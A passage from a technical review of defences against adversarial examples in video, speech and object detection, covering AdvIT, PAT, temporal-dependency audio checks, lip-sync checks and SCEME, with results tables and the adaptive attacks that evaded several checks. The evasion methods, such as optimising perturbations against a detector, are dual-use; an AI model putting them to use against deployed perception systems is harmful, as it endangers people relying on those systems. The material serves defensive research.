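| 2 | 0.983 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 16 | 0.883 | 0.955 | 0.979 |
| 32 | 0.835 | 0.912 | 0.952 |

One possible reason is that a stronger perturbation survives warping better. Using more previous frames recovers most of the loss. Segmentation stayed at 1.00 at every size, and pose estimation never fell below 0.96.

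Xiao and colleagues give a running time of about 0.03 to 0.4 seconds, which they call real-time. At 30 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 0.033 seconds, so only the fastest setting could check every frame before the next one. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 5 metres during a 0.4-second check.

### An attacker who knows about AdvIT

To evade the check, the attacker needs the model to give the same wrong output for the actual and the predicted frame. The adaptive attack by Xiao and colleagues looks for a perturbation E of the current frame X(t) that minimises

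L(g(X(t) + E), Y) + (1/30) Σ_z Σᵢ L(g(warp(X(t−i), F(X(t−i), X(t) + E) + η_z)), Y)

Here g is the model, Y is the output the attacker wants, L measures how far the model's output is from Y, and F estimates the optical flow. The first term covers the actual frame, and the second covers the predictions from each earlier frame X(t−i), averaged over 30 random samples η_z of the noise that the check adds to the flow. This averaging, known as expectation over transformation, is a standard method for attacking randomised defences.

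In the formula, all the pixels in the predicted frame come from earlier frames, and E can influence only the flow, which determines where those pixels go. This makes the attack difficult because the attacker can't add new pixels to the predicted frame and has to produce the false output by rearranging existing ones, while allowing for noise in the rearrangement.

Xiao and colleagues report that the detection rate barely changed under this attack. They also found that perturbations computed against one optical flow estimator rarely transferred to another, so a defender could make the attack harder by keeping the estimator secret.

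This is better evidence than there is for the exception index, but the formula optimises only the current frame. An attacker who can alter the whole video could optimise several frames together, choosing perturbations for the earlier frames that still work after warping. The attacker would then also control the pixels available for the prediction.

### PAT: a cheaper comparison

Estimating optical flow takes time, and Thakur and Li proposed a check that does without it. PAT (pseudo-adversarial training) computes a "transition frame" from three consecutive frames:

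transition = (X(t−1) + X(t+1)) / 2 − X(t)

Suppose a pixel's brightness goes from 100 to 102 to 104 over three frames as the light changes. The average of the outer values is 102, the same as the middle value, so the transition value is 0. If an attacker adds 6 to the middle frame, the transition value becomes −6. This calculation removes most of the background but leaves moving objects and any perturbation that changes from frame to frame.

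A small neural network then classifies transition frames as clean or attacked. To train it without real attacks, Thakur and Li add random noise of varying strength to clean transition frames and use the noisy frames in place of attacked ones. PAT flags a video if the network flags at least three of its frames.

On UCF101, PAT caught 92.9% of videos with a sparse attack, which perturbed 9 of 40 frames, and 88.3% with a dense one. On Jester, a dataset of hand gestures, it caught 80.7% of videos with a sparse attack on 4 of 16 frames. An attack on one frame would normally stay below the limit of three, but it could reach the limit if it also made neighbouring transition frames look suspicious, since each frame appears in three of them.

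PAT's ROC-AUC on UCF101 was 0.976 for sparse attacks and 0.941 for dense ones. Training on real adversarial videos instead of noise raised the dense figure to 0.998 but lowered the sparse one to 0.934. Thakur and Li list 0.97 for AdvIT against sparse attacks, which is practically the same as PAT's score. They also list 0.77 for the check by Jia and colleagues, but this matches the F1 score in the original work, so it is probably not a ROC-AUC.

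Like the exception index, the transition frame misses some perturbations because of its formula. If the attacker adds 6 to the pixel in all three frames, the values are 106, 108 and 110, and the result is again 0. A perturbation that keeps the same values and position in every frame cancels out, as does one that changes at a steady rate. Thakur and Li's dense attack was evidently not of this kind, since PAT detected most of it.

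### Patterns that stay in every frame

A printed patch on the back of a lorry appears in the earlier frames as well as the current one. When AdvIT warps an earlier frame, the patch should move with the lorry to roughly the right place. If the patch then fools the model in both the predicted and actual frames, the outputs agree and the check raises no alarm. Attackers design physical patches to work at different distances and angles, so slight errors in the flow may not stop them. This is an inference from how AdvIT works, not a test result.

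A later method, *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight* (2024), depends on a similar idea. It aims to protect people from deepfakes by adding perturbations that make face detection fail. To save computation, it calculates the perturbation for one frame and uses optical flow to carry it to the neighbouring frames. This assumes that a perturbation can still work after warping, although imperfect flow introduces artefacts, according to the method's description.

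The closest available test of AdvIT partly supports the opposite conclusion. Xie, Yan and Hong (2022), in *Stealthy 3D Poisoning Attack on Video Recognition Models*, studied backdoors, where an attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained model gives a chosen label whenever a certain pattern appears. They placed a 20-by-20-pixel pattern in the bottom right corner of every frame, covering about 0.5% of the picture, and ran AdvIT on the videos.

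The ROC-AUC was between 0.98 and 0.99 for two earlier types of pattern, one random and one optimised. One of these patterns was static, so being present in every frame was not enough to evade the check. Xie and colleagues attribute the result to the patterns' abrupt pixel values, which disrupt the optical flow. The flow estimator might also follow a patch on a lorry more easily than a corner pattern, because the patch moves with its surroundings while the corner pattern stays still as the scene moves behind it.

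Their own pattern was much harder to detect, with a ROC-AUC of 0.61 on UCF101 and 0.59 on a second collection of action videos. They generated it with Perlin noise, a computer-graphics method for producing natural-looking textures such as smoke. The pattern varies smoothly across the picture and over time, so its appearance in one frame largely predicts its appearance in the next. AdvIT also does little better than chance when an attacker adds similar noise to the whole video as an ordinary perturbation, without changing the training data. AdvIT's near-perfect results therefore do not extend to perturbations that change smoothly over time.

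### How reliable optical flow is under attack

AdvIT needs a reasonable estimate of motion, and that estimate comes from a neural network that an attacker can also target. A researcher interviewed in RSIP Vision's *ICCV Daily 2019* (2019) explained that some of these networks estimate motion even when nothing in the scene moves. An adversarial patch amplifies such errors until the estimated motion is close to random.

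Random motion would probably cause AdvIT to raise false alarms rather than miss attacks, because the warped frame would be scrambled and the model's output for it would differ from its output for the actual frame. False alarms could still help an attacker who wants a vehicle to keep stopping or an operator to switch the check off. To evade the check, an attacker needs more precise control of the flow. *Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow* (Koren, 2022) comes closer to this with an attack that targets the motion of particular objects, such as vehicles. An added consistency term makes the attack harder to detect, and its effect on the flow is similar or stronger.

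Zhang and colleagues use the link between optical flow and frames to repair a video. They noticed that attacks on an action classifier also distort the flow, even though the attacker is only trying to change the label. They attribute the classifier's errors partly to the incorrect motion in the distorted flow. But their classifier receives only the flow, so an attack can't change its output without changing the flow. The finding therefore doesn't show that attacks on models that take frames directly as input would also distort the flow.

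The repair adds a second, corrective perturbation to the video. The method estimates the flow, uses it to warp each frame back onto the one before, and measures the remaining difference. It adds a penalty for flow that varies abruptly between neighbouring pixels, then adjusts the video in small steps to reduce the total. The correction needs a size limit, because without one the method could minimise the total by turning every frame the same plain colour. A fuller version also runs the clip backwards and compares frames half a clip apart.

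Across four attacks and two video datasets, the repair improved robustness by up to 72 percentage points. Against adaptive attackers, who knew about the repair, the gain was "over 7 points". The first figure is a maximum, so the two are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that adaptive attacks remove much of the benefit. One of these attacks adds the defender's consistency measure to the attacker's objective, so that the perturbed video already looks consistent before the repair begins. An attacker could try the same against any check that scored videos with this measure.

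### Whether newer attacks are more consistent

Since 2019, some attacks have increased the consistency between frames and others have reduced it. *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (Kim, 2023) uses only an image model to compute a universal perturbation (one that works on many different videos), with a term that deliberately makes the features of neighbouring frames less similar. This should make the attack easier for a check like AdvIT to detect, provided the differences also show up in the model's outputs.

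The flickering attack in *Over the Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, 2021) shifts the colour of each frame as a whole. Neighbouring frames no longer match in colour, so a comparison based on warping could detect the attack. But lighting changes in ordinary videos have the same effect, so a threshold strict enough to catch the attack might also flag a clip in which someone switches on a lamp.

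*ReToMe-VA* (2024) presents an attack that uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to alter inconspicuous details of the frames while keeping the motion smooth. Compared with several other attacks, it came first or second on five measures of quality over time, and first for smooth motion and lack of flicker. These measures describe the appearance of the video, not the output of the model under attack, so they don't establish that the attack would evade AdvIT. However, smoothness over time also distinguished the Perlin pattern that AdvIT mostly missed from the patterns it caught.

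## Speech recognition: a temporal check that outside researchers retested

A speech recogniser also uses context to transcribe a recording, because a sound is easier to identify together with the sounds around it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) based a check on this dependence in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*. It resembles the overlapping-crop check, but it cuts a recording short instead of cropping a picture. Unlike the crop check, it has been tested by an outside team with an adaptive attack.

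### Comparing the start of a recording with the whole

The check transcribes the recording twice, once in full and once cut off after a fraction *k* of its length, usually half. It then takes the first part of the full transcript, up to the length of the short one, and measures how much the two texts differ. The usual measure is the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions that turn one text into the other, and N is the number of words in the reference text.

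Suppose someone records "the train to Leeds leaves at nine tonight". The model transcribes the whole recording correctly but transcribes the first half alone as "the train to leads". This differs from the start of the full transcript in one word of four, so the WER is 0.25. An attacker then perturbs the recording so that the full transcript becomes "unlock the back door and disable the alarm". The model now transcribes the first half alone as "on the train though", which differs from "unlock the back door" in three words of four, so the WER is 0.75. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the second recording and pass the first.

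Cutting a recording, like cropping an image, removes part of the input that supported the false transcript. Yang and colleagues tested DeepSpeech, a recogniser that processes recordings in both directions, so its output for the first half depends partly on the second half. In one of their examples, DeepSpeech transcribed the full recording as "this is an adversarial example" but the first half alone as "thes on adequate".

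Clean recordings also change a little at the cut, where a word may lose its ending. This matters more when there are few words to compare. Yang and colleagues did not test this check on one-second voice commands, because such clips have little temporal structure.

### The original results

The main attack, by Carlini and Wagner, makes the model output a phrase the attacker chooses. When attackers did not know about the check, it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.930 on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and 0.936 on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The clips lasted about four seconds on average. A small neural network trained directly to separate clean from attacked recordings reached 0.645 and 0.712.

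Yang and colleagues then tried to evade their own check. Perturbing only the first part of a recording succeeded 2% of the time, and attacking the two parts separately before joining them failed altogether. A third attack, which optimised the whole recording and its first part together, succeeded more often. The table shows the ROC-AUC for different cuts.

| Cuts the attacker prepared for | Cut the defender used | ROC-AUC, word errors | ROC-AUC, character errors |
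| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.518 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.957 | 0.965 |
| 1/2 | random, 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.889 | 0.882 |
| 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.665 | 0.682 |
| 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 | random, 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.785 | 0.832 |

When an attacker knew where the recording would be cut, the check performed close to chance. Yang and colleagues therefore relied on random cuts, which they described as robust in all cases. But when the attacker prepared for three cuts instead of one, the check's score with random cuts fell from 0.889 to 0.785. That suggests an attacker could learn to prepare for the whole range of cuts, as may be possible with image crops.

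### The retest

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences, including this check, the only one that did not concern image classification. They attacked the version with random cuts, and every attacked recording both produced the attacker's phrase and passed the check.

The outside researchers set no limit on the noise, so the amount of noise the attack needed is more informative than its 100% success rate. Without the check, the median attack changed the waveform by at most 41 steps on a scale of 65,536. With the check, it needed 46 steps, an increase of about 12%, or 1 decibel, so the check made the attack only slightly more conspicuous.

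Tramèr and colleagues had suspected an error in the original evaluation because its attacks sometimes failed even with unlimited noise. An attacker with no noise limit should always succeed, if only by drowning out the original speech. They thought the cause might be the way the attack balanced its two goals or the complexity of the code it built on. Yang and colleagues had not released the code for their adaptive attack, so nobody could confirm either.

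The attack in the retest succeeded with almost the same objective that Yang and colleagues had described, including the balance between the two goals, so their idea was sound and the fault probably lay in how they carried it out. Other context checks may have the same problem, because the main evidence that they resist evasion often comes from a single attack that the check's inventors wrote.

*DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) cites a second successful evasion, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues in 2020. That attack preserved the correlations over time that the check tests for.

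### Attacks that only garble the text

Some attackers only want the transcript to be wrong. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) describes an attack that removes faint components of the sound that speech recognisers depend on but people hardly notice. One intended use is to help dissidents avoid automated surveillance of phone calls. The temporal check had a ROC-AUC of 0.527, close to chance, on 534 clean recordings and an initial set of 266 attacked ones.

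Even this figure may overstate how well the check works, because the researchers removed 20% of the attacked recordings before computing it. For those recordings, the recogniser returned no text, either for the whole recording or for its first part. Two empty transcripts match, so the check would have passed these recordings.

Pizarro and colleagues found the same weakness more broadly in their DistriBlock tests, which ran the temporal check on seven recognisers in four languages. The check's average ROC-AUC was 0.95 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, but between 0.55 and 0.78 for three untargeted attacks, which have no target phrase. To catch at least half of the untargeted attacks, the check had to flag 52% of clean recordings on average.

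Untargeted attacks can evade the temporal check, probably because they damage each stretch of speech more or less independently. The recognizer then transcribes the first half as the same wrong words whether or not the second half follows, so the check finds no contradiction. Local attacks evade the crop check similarly. Pizarro and colleagues consider untargeted attacks less threatening, which is reasonable for a voice assistant but less so for automatic captions or a system that monitors emergency calls.

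### Newer recognisers and newer checks

The temporal check still works on newer models when the attacker is unaware of it. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) measured a ROC-AUC of 0.81 to 0.96 across twelve recognisers, including 0.91 to 0.96 for versions of OpenAI's Whisper. They had to leave out recordings of one or two words, the length of many voice commands, because the check failed completely on them.

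Their own check runs the recogniser at three levels of numerical precision and compares the transcripts. It uses no context, so it is closer to feature squeezing than to a context check. Against attackers who did not know about it, it scored between 0.75 and 0.98. An adaptive attack reduced the score to 0.47 or 0.48 and made the recogniser output the target phrase every time.

The attack needed much more noise to evade this check when it was combined with DistriBlock, which measures the recogniser's uncertainty. Against the precision check alone, the speech was 17 to 19 decibels above the noise, or roughly 50 to 75 times its energy. Against one of the combinations, the speech ranged from 0.5 decibels below the noise to 3.6 decibels above it. The attack still evaded the combined check, whose ROC-AUC was near 0.5, about chance level.

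Pizarro and colleagues argue that such noise reveals the attack to a human listener. But the listener doesn't hear the hidden command and might blame the noise on a poor connection. An automatic alternative, proposed in the DistriBlock work, is to filter the recording and check whether the transcript changes. This check separated noisy adaptive attacks from clean speech with an average accuracy of up to 97%, but those attacks were designed to evade DistriBlock, not the filter.

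Research on speaker verification, which confirms who is speaking, has a related gap. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) notes that leading checks often assume the attacker targeted the defender's own model. It offers a check meant to work without that assumption and a dataset that includes attacks played through the air.

### What an adaptive test has to show

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) found that many early checks failed even against attackers who didn't know which defence they faced. Adaptive tests, in which the attacker tailors the attack to the defence, were rare then. By 2020, according to Tramèr and colleagues, researchers ran them on nearly all new defences, and the problem had become the quality of the tests.

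*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires an adaptive attack to come after the defence is completely specified, so if the defender then changes the defence, the test has to start again. The paper also recommends scoring a defence against the best attack for each input. If one attack evades a check on half of all recordings and another evades it on the other half, each is only 50% effective alone, but an attacker who can choose between them always succeeds.

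Some warning signs are visible in the results alone. An attack without a size limit should always succeed, and an adaptive attack should do clearly better than one that ignores the defence. The adaptive attacks on the crop check and AdvIT mostly did not do clearly better.

An attack also needs enough steps to reach its full strength. Tramèr and colleagues cut one image defence's accuracy from 48% to 10% by taking more and larger steps. They conclude that no standard attack can replace careful work on each defence, so a failed attack is stronger evidence for a defence when more effort went into it.

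### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) gives a reason to doubt near-perfect detection results even before anyone has tried to break the detector. He treats the model and its check as one system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean input *x* up to a distance ε if it accepts *x* and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every other input within ε of *x*.

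From such a system, one can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust up to ε/2:

1. The attacker moves *x* by at most ε/2, to *x̂*. If the system accepts *x̂*, the classifier uses its label. The label is correct, because *x̂* is within ε of *x*.
2. If the system rejects *x̂*, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of *x̂* for one that the system accepts.
3. At least one exists, because *x* itself is within ε/2 of *x̂* and the system accepts it.
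4. The search may find a different input, *x′*. It is at most ε/2 from *x̂*, which is at most ε/2 from *x*, so *x′* is within ε of *x*. Since the system accepts *x′*, its label is correct.

The proof assumes a true distance measure, in which a direct route is never longer than a detour (the triangle inequality, used in step 4). It counts rejecting a clean input as an error, which rules out a system that rejects everything. It also requires robustness against every perturbation within ε, including untried ones. The search in step 2 may take impractically long.

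If a system is robust on 90% of inputs at a limit of 8/255, the classifier is therefore robust on at least 90% at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without extra data was robust at 4/255 on about 79% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The detection claim would imply a large advance in robust classification.

Tramèr's classifier is too slow to be practical, but he argues that it would still be an achievement because it needs no more training data than the original system, and data seems to limit robustness more than computing power does. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether unlimited computation would help. His result is therefore a reason to be suspicious of detection claims, but it doesn't prove any particular one false.

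### Applying the result to published checks

Tramèr compares published checks with classifiers by subtracting the check's false positive rate, the share of attacks it misses and the model's ordinary error rate from 100%. The published rates for one check, 20%, 19% and 5%, imply a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier reached 10% against perturbations half as large.

The results of twelve of the fourteen checks he examined implied classifiers much better than the best available. One of the fourteen was feature squeezing, whose results on a large photograph collection implied a classifier scoring 67%, when the best scored 54%. Most of the fourteen had no adaptive test. For methods with mathematical guarantees, which rule out exaggeration, the figure was 37% with rejection at 8/255, close to the 39% without rejection at 4/255.

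A ROC-AUC alone can't be converted this way, because it does not give the error rates at a particular threshold. This excludes Yang and colleagues' 0.936 from the comparison, along with most results for context checks. Detection accuracy without a stated perturbation limit can't be compared either. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports 97–98% for image classifiers, falling to 84–90% against an adaptive attacker who knows the design but not a secret string of bits.

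The theorem does not cover adversarial patches either. The size of a patch is usually the number of adjoining pixels it covers, which is not a true distance. Two small patches in opposite corners are each a small change, but no single small patch covers both, so step 4 fails.

Tramèr doesn't discuss checks that also use evidence the attacker can't alter, such as data from a second sensor. The same construction would work with that sensor's data held fixed, but the resulting classifier would use the sensor as well. Comparing it with classifiers that use only the image would be unfair, since the extra evidence might make the task much easier. A strong detection result would therefore be less suspicious. This exception doesn't apply to the temporal check, because both of its transcripts come from the recording that the attacker perturbed.

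### Comparing speech with lip movements

A video of the speaker's face could supply that second source of evidence. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, Ma, Petridis and Pantic (2019) protect models that use both audio and video by checking whether the sound matches the speaker's lip movements. They cite the work of Yang and colleagues as the inspiration for this check.

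The check uses SyncNet, an existing network that measures how well audio and video line up. For each window of five video frames, SyncNet compares the picture with the sound at different time shifts, up to one second either way. The confidence score is the median distance between the two minus the smallest distance. If the smallest distance is 4 and the median is 11, the score is 7, because one shift fits much better than the rest. If a perturbation raises the smallest distance to 8 and leaves the median unchanged, the score falls to 3. The check flags videos with low scores.

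Ma and colleagues attacked the sound and the picture together. The ROC-AUC ranged from 0.77 to 0.99 for clips of single words, which are too short for the temporal check, and from 0.74 to 0.90 for six-word sentences. The highest score was against a crude one-step attack with loud noise, which still left the model 10% accurate. The lowest score for single words was against a quieter, multi-step attack that did more damage, reducing accuracy from 97% to 0.07%.

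They reported no attack designed to fool SyncNet as well. An attacker who controls both the audio and the video could presumably optimise against SyncNet too, as Tramèr and colleagues did against the temporal check when they retested it. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) found that the correlation between sound and picture weakens perturbations, but it also presents two new attacks on models that use both.

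An attacker who can only add sound, for instance through a loudspeaker in the room, cannot change how the speaker's lips move. Checking whether the sound and lips are synchronised may still miss the attack, because a quiet perturbation leaves the original speech in the recording, in time with the lips, while the recogniser outputs different words. A more direct check would compare the transcript with the output of a separate lip-reading model. That model would make mistakes, but the attacker would have to find a false phrase that also fits the visible mouth movements.

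## Object detection: checking whether an object fits its scene

Comparing a model's answers on overlapping crops, neighbouring frames or shortened recordings tests whether those answers are consistent. These checks don't use any knowledge of which objects belong in which scenes, so they miss a wrong answer that stays the same. Li and colleagues trained a system called SCEME on ordinary photographs to learn which surroundings are normal for each class of object. It flags objects that don't match their surroundings.

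### The object detector and the attacker

SCEME defends Faster R-CNN, a two-stage object detector. The first stage proposes regions of the image that might contain an object, usually several overlapping regions for each object. The detector summarises each region as a list of numbers called a feature vector. The second stage uses this vector to assign the region to a class, or to "background", and adjusts its bounding box.

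Li and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the object detector's parameters and training data, and perturbs one object or one region of background to make the detector's second stage fail. They leave out attacks on the first stage because they knew of none. They call this a strong white-box attack, but the attacker has white-box access only to the object detector, and none of the attacks they test is designed to evade SCEME.

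### Four kinds of context

SCEME draws on four kinds of relationship between a region and the rest of the image:

- Same-object context, also called spatial context, links regions that cover the same object. If four boxes over a sign contain a stop sign, a fifth box there should not contain a bird.
- Object–object context covers which objects occur together, and their usual relative positions and sizes.
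- Object–background context links an object to the background regions that normally accompany it, such as the pedestrian crossing near a stop sign.
- Object–scene context treats the whole image as one large region and relates the object to that.

The crop check tests something close to same-object context, since it compares several views of one object. The other three kinds of context concern whether the object fits its scene.

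### From regions to a context profile

SCEME represents the image as a graph. Every proposed region is a node linked to all the others, and another node stands for the whole scene. Each region's node starts with the feature vector *r* from Faster R-CNN. SCEME then updates this vector with information from elsewhere in the image.

For each region, an attention mechanism weights all the other regions according to their appearance, relative position and relative size. SCEME multiplies their feature vectors by these weights and adds the results to get a single message *v*. The training data does not label which regions are background or which ones cover the same object, so the attention mechanism has to learn which relationships are useful. The scene node sends a separate message.

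A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small neural network with a memory, merges each message with the region's own features. It does this with two gates, which are vectors of values between 0 and 1 that the network computes from *r* and *v*. In the usual form of a GRU, the updated features are

r_new = γᵤ · r + (1 − γᵤ) · r̃

Here γᵤ is the update gate, and r̃ is a candidate computed from the message and the part of *r* that the reset gate γᵣ lets through. If a feature has the value 2 and its candidate value is 0, the new value is 1.8 with an update gate of 0.9 and 0.6 with a gate of 0.3. The gate values therefore indicate how strongly the surroundings changed the description of the region. One GRU handles the message from the other regions, another handles the one from the scene, and SCEME averages the two results.

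Li and colleagues trained this network to detect objects in clean photographs while keeping Faster R-CNN fixed. During training they randomly dropped some of each region's own features, which forced the network to rely more on the surroundings. They report that the result detects objects better than Faster R-CNN alone. The check doesn't use these improved detections, however. It uses the gates, which it combines with the original features into the region's context profile:

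x = [r, γᵤ₁, γᵤ₂, γᵣ₁, γᵣ₂]

Li and colleagues call *r* the node features and the four gate vectors, two from each GRU, the edge features.

### One auto-encoder for each class

An auto-encoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It learns what its training examples have in common, so it reconstructs similar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. SCEME has a separate auto-encoder for each class and one for background. Li and colleagues trained each one on the profiles of all regions that Faster R-CNN assigned to its class in the training images. These regions include the detector's ordinary mistakes, which probably makes the check more tolerant of them.

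To check a region, SCEME passes the region's profile to the auto-encoder for the class that Faster R-CNN assigned to it. It then measures the reconstruction error with the smooth L1 loss. If an original value and its reconstruction differ by *d*, the loss is d²/2 when |d| is below 1 and |d| − 1/2 otherwise. SCEME flags the region if the error exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a photograph shows a stop sign, two cars and a pedestrian crossing, and stickers on the sign make the detector classify it as a speed limit sign. The first stage still proposes several boxes over the sign, and others over the cars and parts of the road. For a box on the sign, the attention mechanism gives weight to the crossing and the cars, and the GRUs merge this information with the features of the sign. Because the detector reported a speed limit sign, the profile goes to the auto-encoder for speed limit signs, which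 was trained mostly on profiles of signs along open roads. It reconstructs the profile badly, with an error of, say, 0.9 against a threshold of 0.5, so SCEME flags the box. The stop-sign auto-encoder might have had an error of only 0.2, but SCEME doesn't run it and so doesn't suggest the right label.

The sign itself, rather than the crossing, may have triggered the alarm, because the profile also contains the sign's own features and a red octagon is unusual for a speed limit sign anywhere. An alarm can mean that the object's appearance is unusual for its reported class, that its surroundings are unusual for that class, or that the appearance and surroundings don't go together.

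Hiding attacks leave no detected object to examine, but SCEME can still use the boxes from the first stage. If the stickers make the detector treat the stop sign as background, the boxes over the sign usually remain, and the background auto-encoder can test their profiles. Li and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of hidden objects had no box left. If an attacker could also suppress these boxes, SCEME would have nothing to test.

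### Results on six attacks

Li and colleagues tested SCEME on two standard collections of photographs. PASCAL VOC has 20 classes and an average of 2.3 objects per image, and COCO has 80 classes and an average of 7.7. Many COCO classes had too few examples to train an auto-encoder, so the COCO tests cover only background, stop signs and the ten classes with the most profiles.

The digital attacks change pixels inside the object's box in many small steps. The "physical" attacks are stickers with smooth patterns and printable colours, but Li and colleagues added them to the images digitally. This favours the attacker, who does not have to deal with printing or lighting. The table gives the ROC-AUC for SCEME, a version of SCEME that uses only the node features, and two other methods.

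| Dataset and attack | Feature squeezing | Co-occurrence graph | SCEME, node features only | SCEME, full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VOC, digital miscategorisation | 0.724 | 0.675 | 0.866 | 0.938 |
| VOC, digital hiding | 0.620 | – | 0.976 | 0.981 |
| VOC, digital appearing | 0.597 | – | 0.828 | 0.869 |
| VOC, physical miscategorisation | 0.779 | 0.810 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| VOC, physical hiding | 0.661 | – | 0.964 | 0.976 |
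| VOC, physical appearing | 0.653 | – | 0.927 | 0.970 |
| COCO, digital miscategorisation | 0.681 | 0.605 | 0.901 | 0.959 |
| COCO, digital hiding | 0.682 | – | 0.976 | 0.984 |
| COCO, digital appearing | 0.578 | – | 0.810 | 0.886 |
| COCO, physical miscategorisation | 0.699 | 0.546 | 0.972 | 0.989 |
| COCO, physical hiding | 0.687 | – | 0.954 | 0.968 |
| COCO, physical appearing | 0.540 | – | 0.971 | 0.989 |

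The full system's ROC-AUC was above 0.95 in nine of the twelve tests. It did worst on digital appearing attacks, where the result depended heavily on the false object's position. On VOC, the ROC-AUC was 0.924 when the false object overlapped a real one with an IoU of 0.4 to 0.5, but 0.748 when it overlapped none. A false object on top of a real one is easier to detect because it contradicts the other boxes there, while a false pedestrian on an empty stretch of road has much less to contradict.

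Li and colleagues expected detection to depend little on how an attacker computes the perturbation. When they replaced the many-step digital attack with the one-step fast gradient sign method, the ROC-AUC for miscategorisation rose from 0.938 to 0.947 on VOC and fell from 0.959 to 0.915 on COCO. This is a weak test, though, because the two attacks are closely related.

Feature squeezing may have scored low partly because of how Li and colleagues adapted it. Their version uses a separate classifier, trained on individual objects, instead of the attacked model. A perturbation computed against Faster R-CNN may not have fooled that classifier, and in that case squeezing had little to undo.

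### Co-occurrence alone

The co-occurrence graph is a simpler method based on which classes appear together. It takes the 20 regions with the most confident labels and links the region being checked to all the others. It then combines the detector's class probabilities with how often each pair of classes appears together in the training images. It flags the region if the relationships it infers from the image, given the reported label, differ too much from those in the training data. It can't check for hiding or appearing attacks because it has no co-occurrence statistics for background.

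The co-occurrence graph did little better than chance on COCO, scoring 0.605 for digital and 0.546 for physical miscategorisation. This is surprising because COCO images contain more objects than VOC images and so offer more pairs to compare. The implementation may have been weak, and later checks use a language model to judge much the same information. But the graph is the only method in the comparison that relies solely on how well the objects' classes go together, and its results give little support to the idea that SCEME succeeded mainly by using this information.

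### The stop-sign test

Li and colleagues also tested 1,000 perturbed stop signs from COCO, all of which Faster R-CNN misclassified. The table shows how many each method caught at different false positive rates.

| False positive rate | Feature squeezing | SCEME, node features only | SCEME, full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0% | 33% | 54% |
| 0.5% | 0% | 52% | 67% |
| 1% | 0% | 64% | 74% |
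| 5% | 3% | 83% | 89% |
| 10% | 8% | 91% | 93% |

A check that flagged regions at random would catch 5% of the signs at a false positive rate of 5%, and 10% at a rate of 10%. Feature squeezing caught only 3% and 8% at those rates, which is further evidence that this version of it was a poor baseline. The full system's recall at low false positive rates is more impressive, but it still misses nearly half of the perturbed signs at a rate of 0.1% and about a quarter at 1%.

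The test also leaves out the mistake that motivated SCEME, a stop sign labelled as a speed limit sign. COCO has no class for speed limit signs, so Faster R-CNN could not have reported one. The tests on COCO covered wrong labels for which SCEME had an auto-encoder, presumably classes such as "car", "bowl" and "giraffe". Labelling a stop sign as a speed limit sign would probably be harder to detect than labelling it as a giraffe, because a speed limit sign also stands on a pole beside a road with traffic, while a giraffe differs from a stop sign in shape, colour, size and setting.

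### How much of this is due to context

With only node features and no gates, SCEME scored 0.866 for digital miscategorisation on VOC, compared with 0.938 for the full system. The gates more than halved the share of comparisons in which an attacked region looked less suspicious than a clean one, from 13.4% to 6.2%. For digital hiding, the gates raised the score only from 0.976 to 0.981. Hidden objects are apparently detectable mainly because their features don't look like background.

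The gates also help most when false alarms have to be rare. In the stop-sign test, they raised recall from 33% to 54% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but only from 91% to 93% at 10%.

Most of SCEME's ability to detect attacks therefore seems to come from the node features. In that respect it resembles Nakka and Salzmann's check for segmentation, which also looks for unusual internal features. But node features reflect the object's surroundings as well as the object itself because, as Li and colleagues point out, each feature in Faster R-CNN depends on an area of the image that grows from layer to layer and eventually covers all of it.

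*ContextShift* suggests that this dependence is strong. In one experiment, the benchmark places single objects on different natural backgrounds without changing the objects. Faster R-CNN missed 227% more objects than before, and four newer detectors (Deformable DETR, D-FINE, RF-DETR and YOLO26M) missed between 90% and 184% more. Some of this may come from pasting objects into new images, but the benchmark found a similar dependence on background in unaltered photographs.

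The edge features also mix context with appearance, because the network computes the gates from the region's own features as well as from the message. The gates may therefore partly describe the object a second time. The improvement from adding them could understate the contribution of context, since the node features already contain some, or overstate it, since the gates also reflect appearance. One way to separate context from appearance would be to compute the node features from a crop of the object alone. Another would be to test the edge features on their own, which Li and colleagues did not report.

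SCEME detected digital miscategorisation best in images with only one object, which is some indirect evidence that other objects don't provide most of the information it uses to detect these attacks. Its ROC-AUC for images with one object was 0.927 on VOC and 0.976 on COCO, compared with 0.889 and 0.891 for images with four. The results for appearing attacks fit better with other objects providing most of the information. For digital appearing attacks on VOC, the ROC-AUC rose from 0.829 with one object to 0.968 with six.

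Li and colleagues attribute the dip to object size. Objects are usually smaller in images that contain more of them, which weakens same-object context, and the relationships between objects make up for this only when there are several. Consistent with this, SCEME works better when the detector proposes more boxes for the attacked object. For digital miscategorisation on VOC, its score was 0.830 with up to three boxes and 0.950 with nine to twelve. However, objects with many boxes are probably also larger and clearer, so same-object context may not be the only reason.

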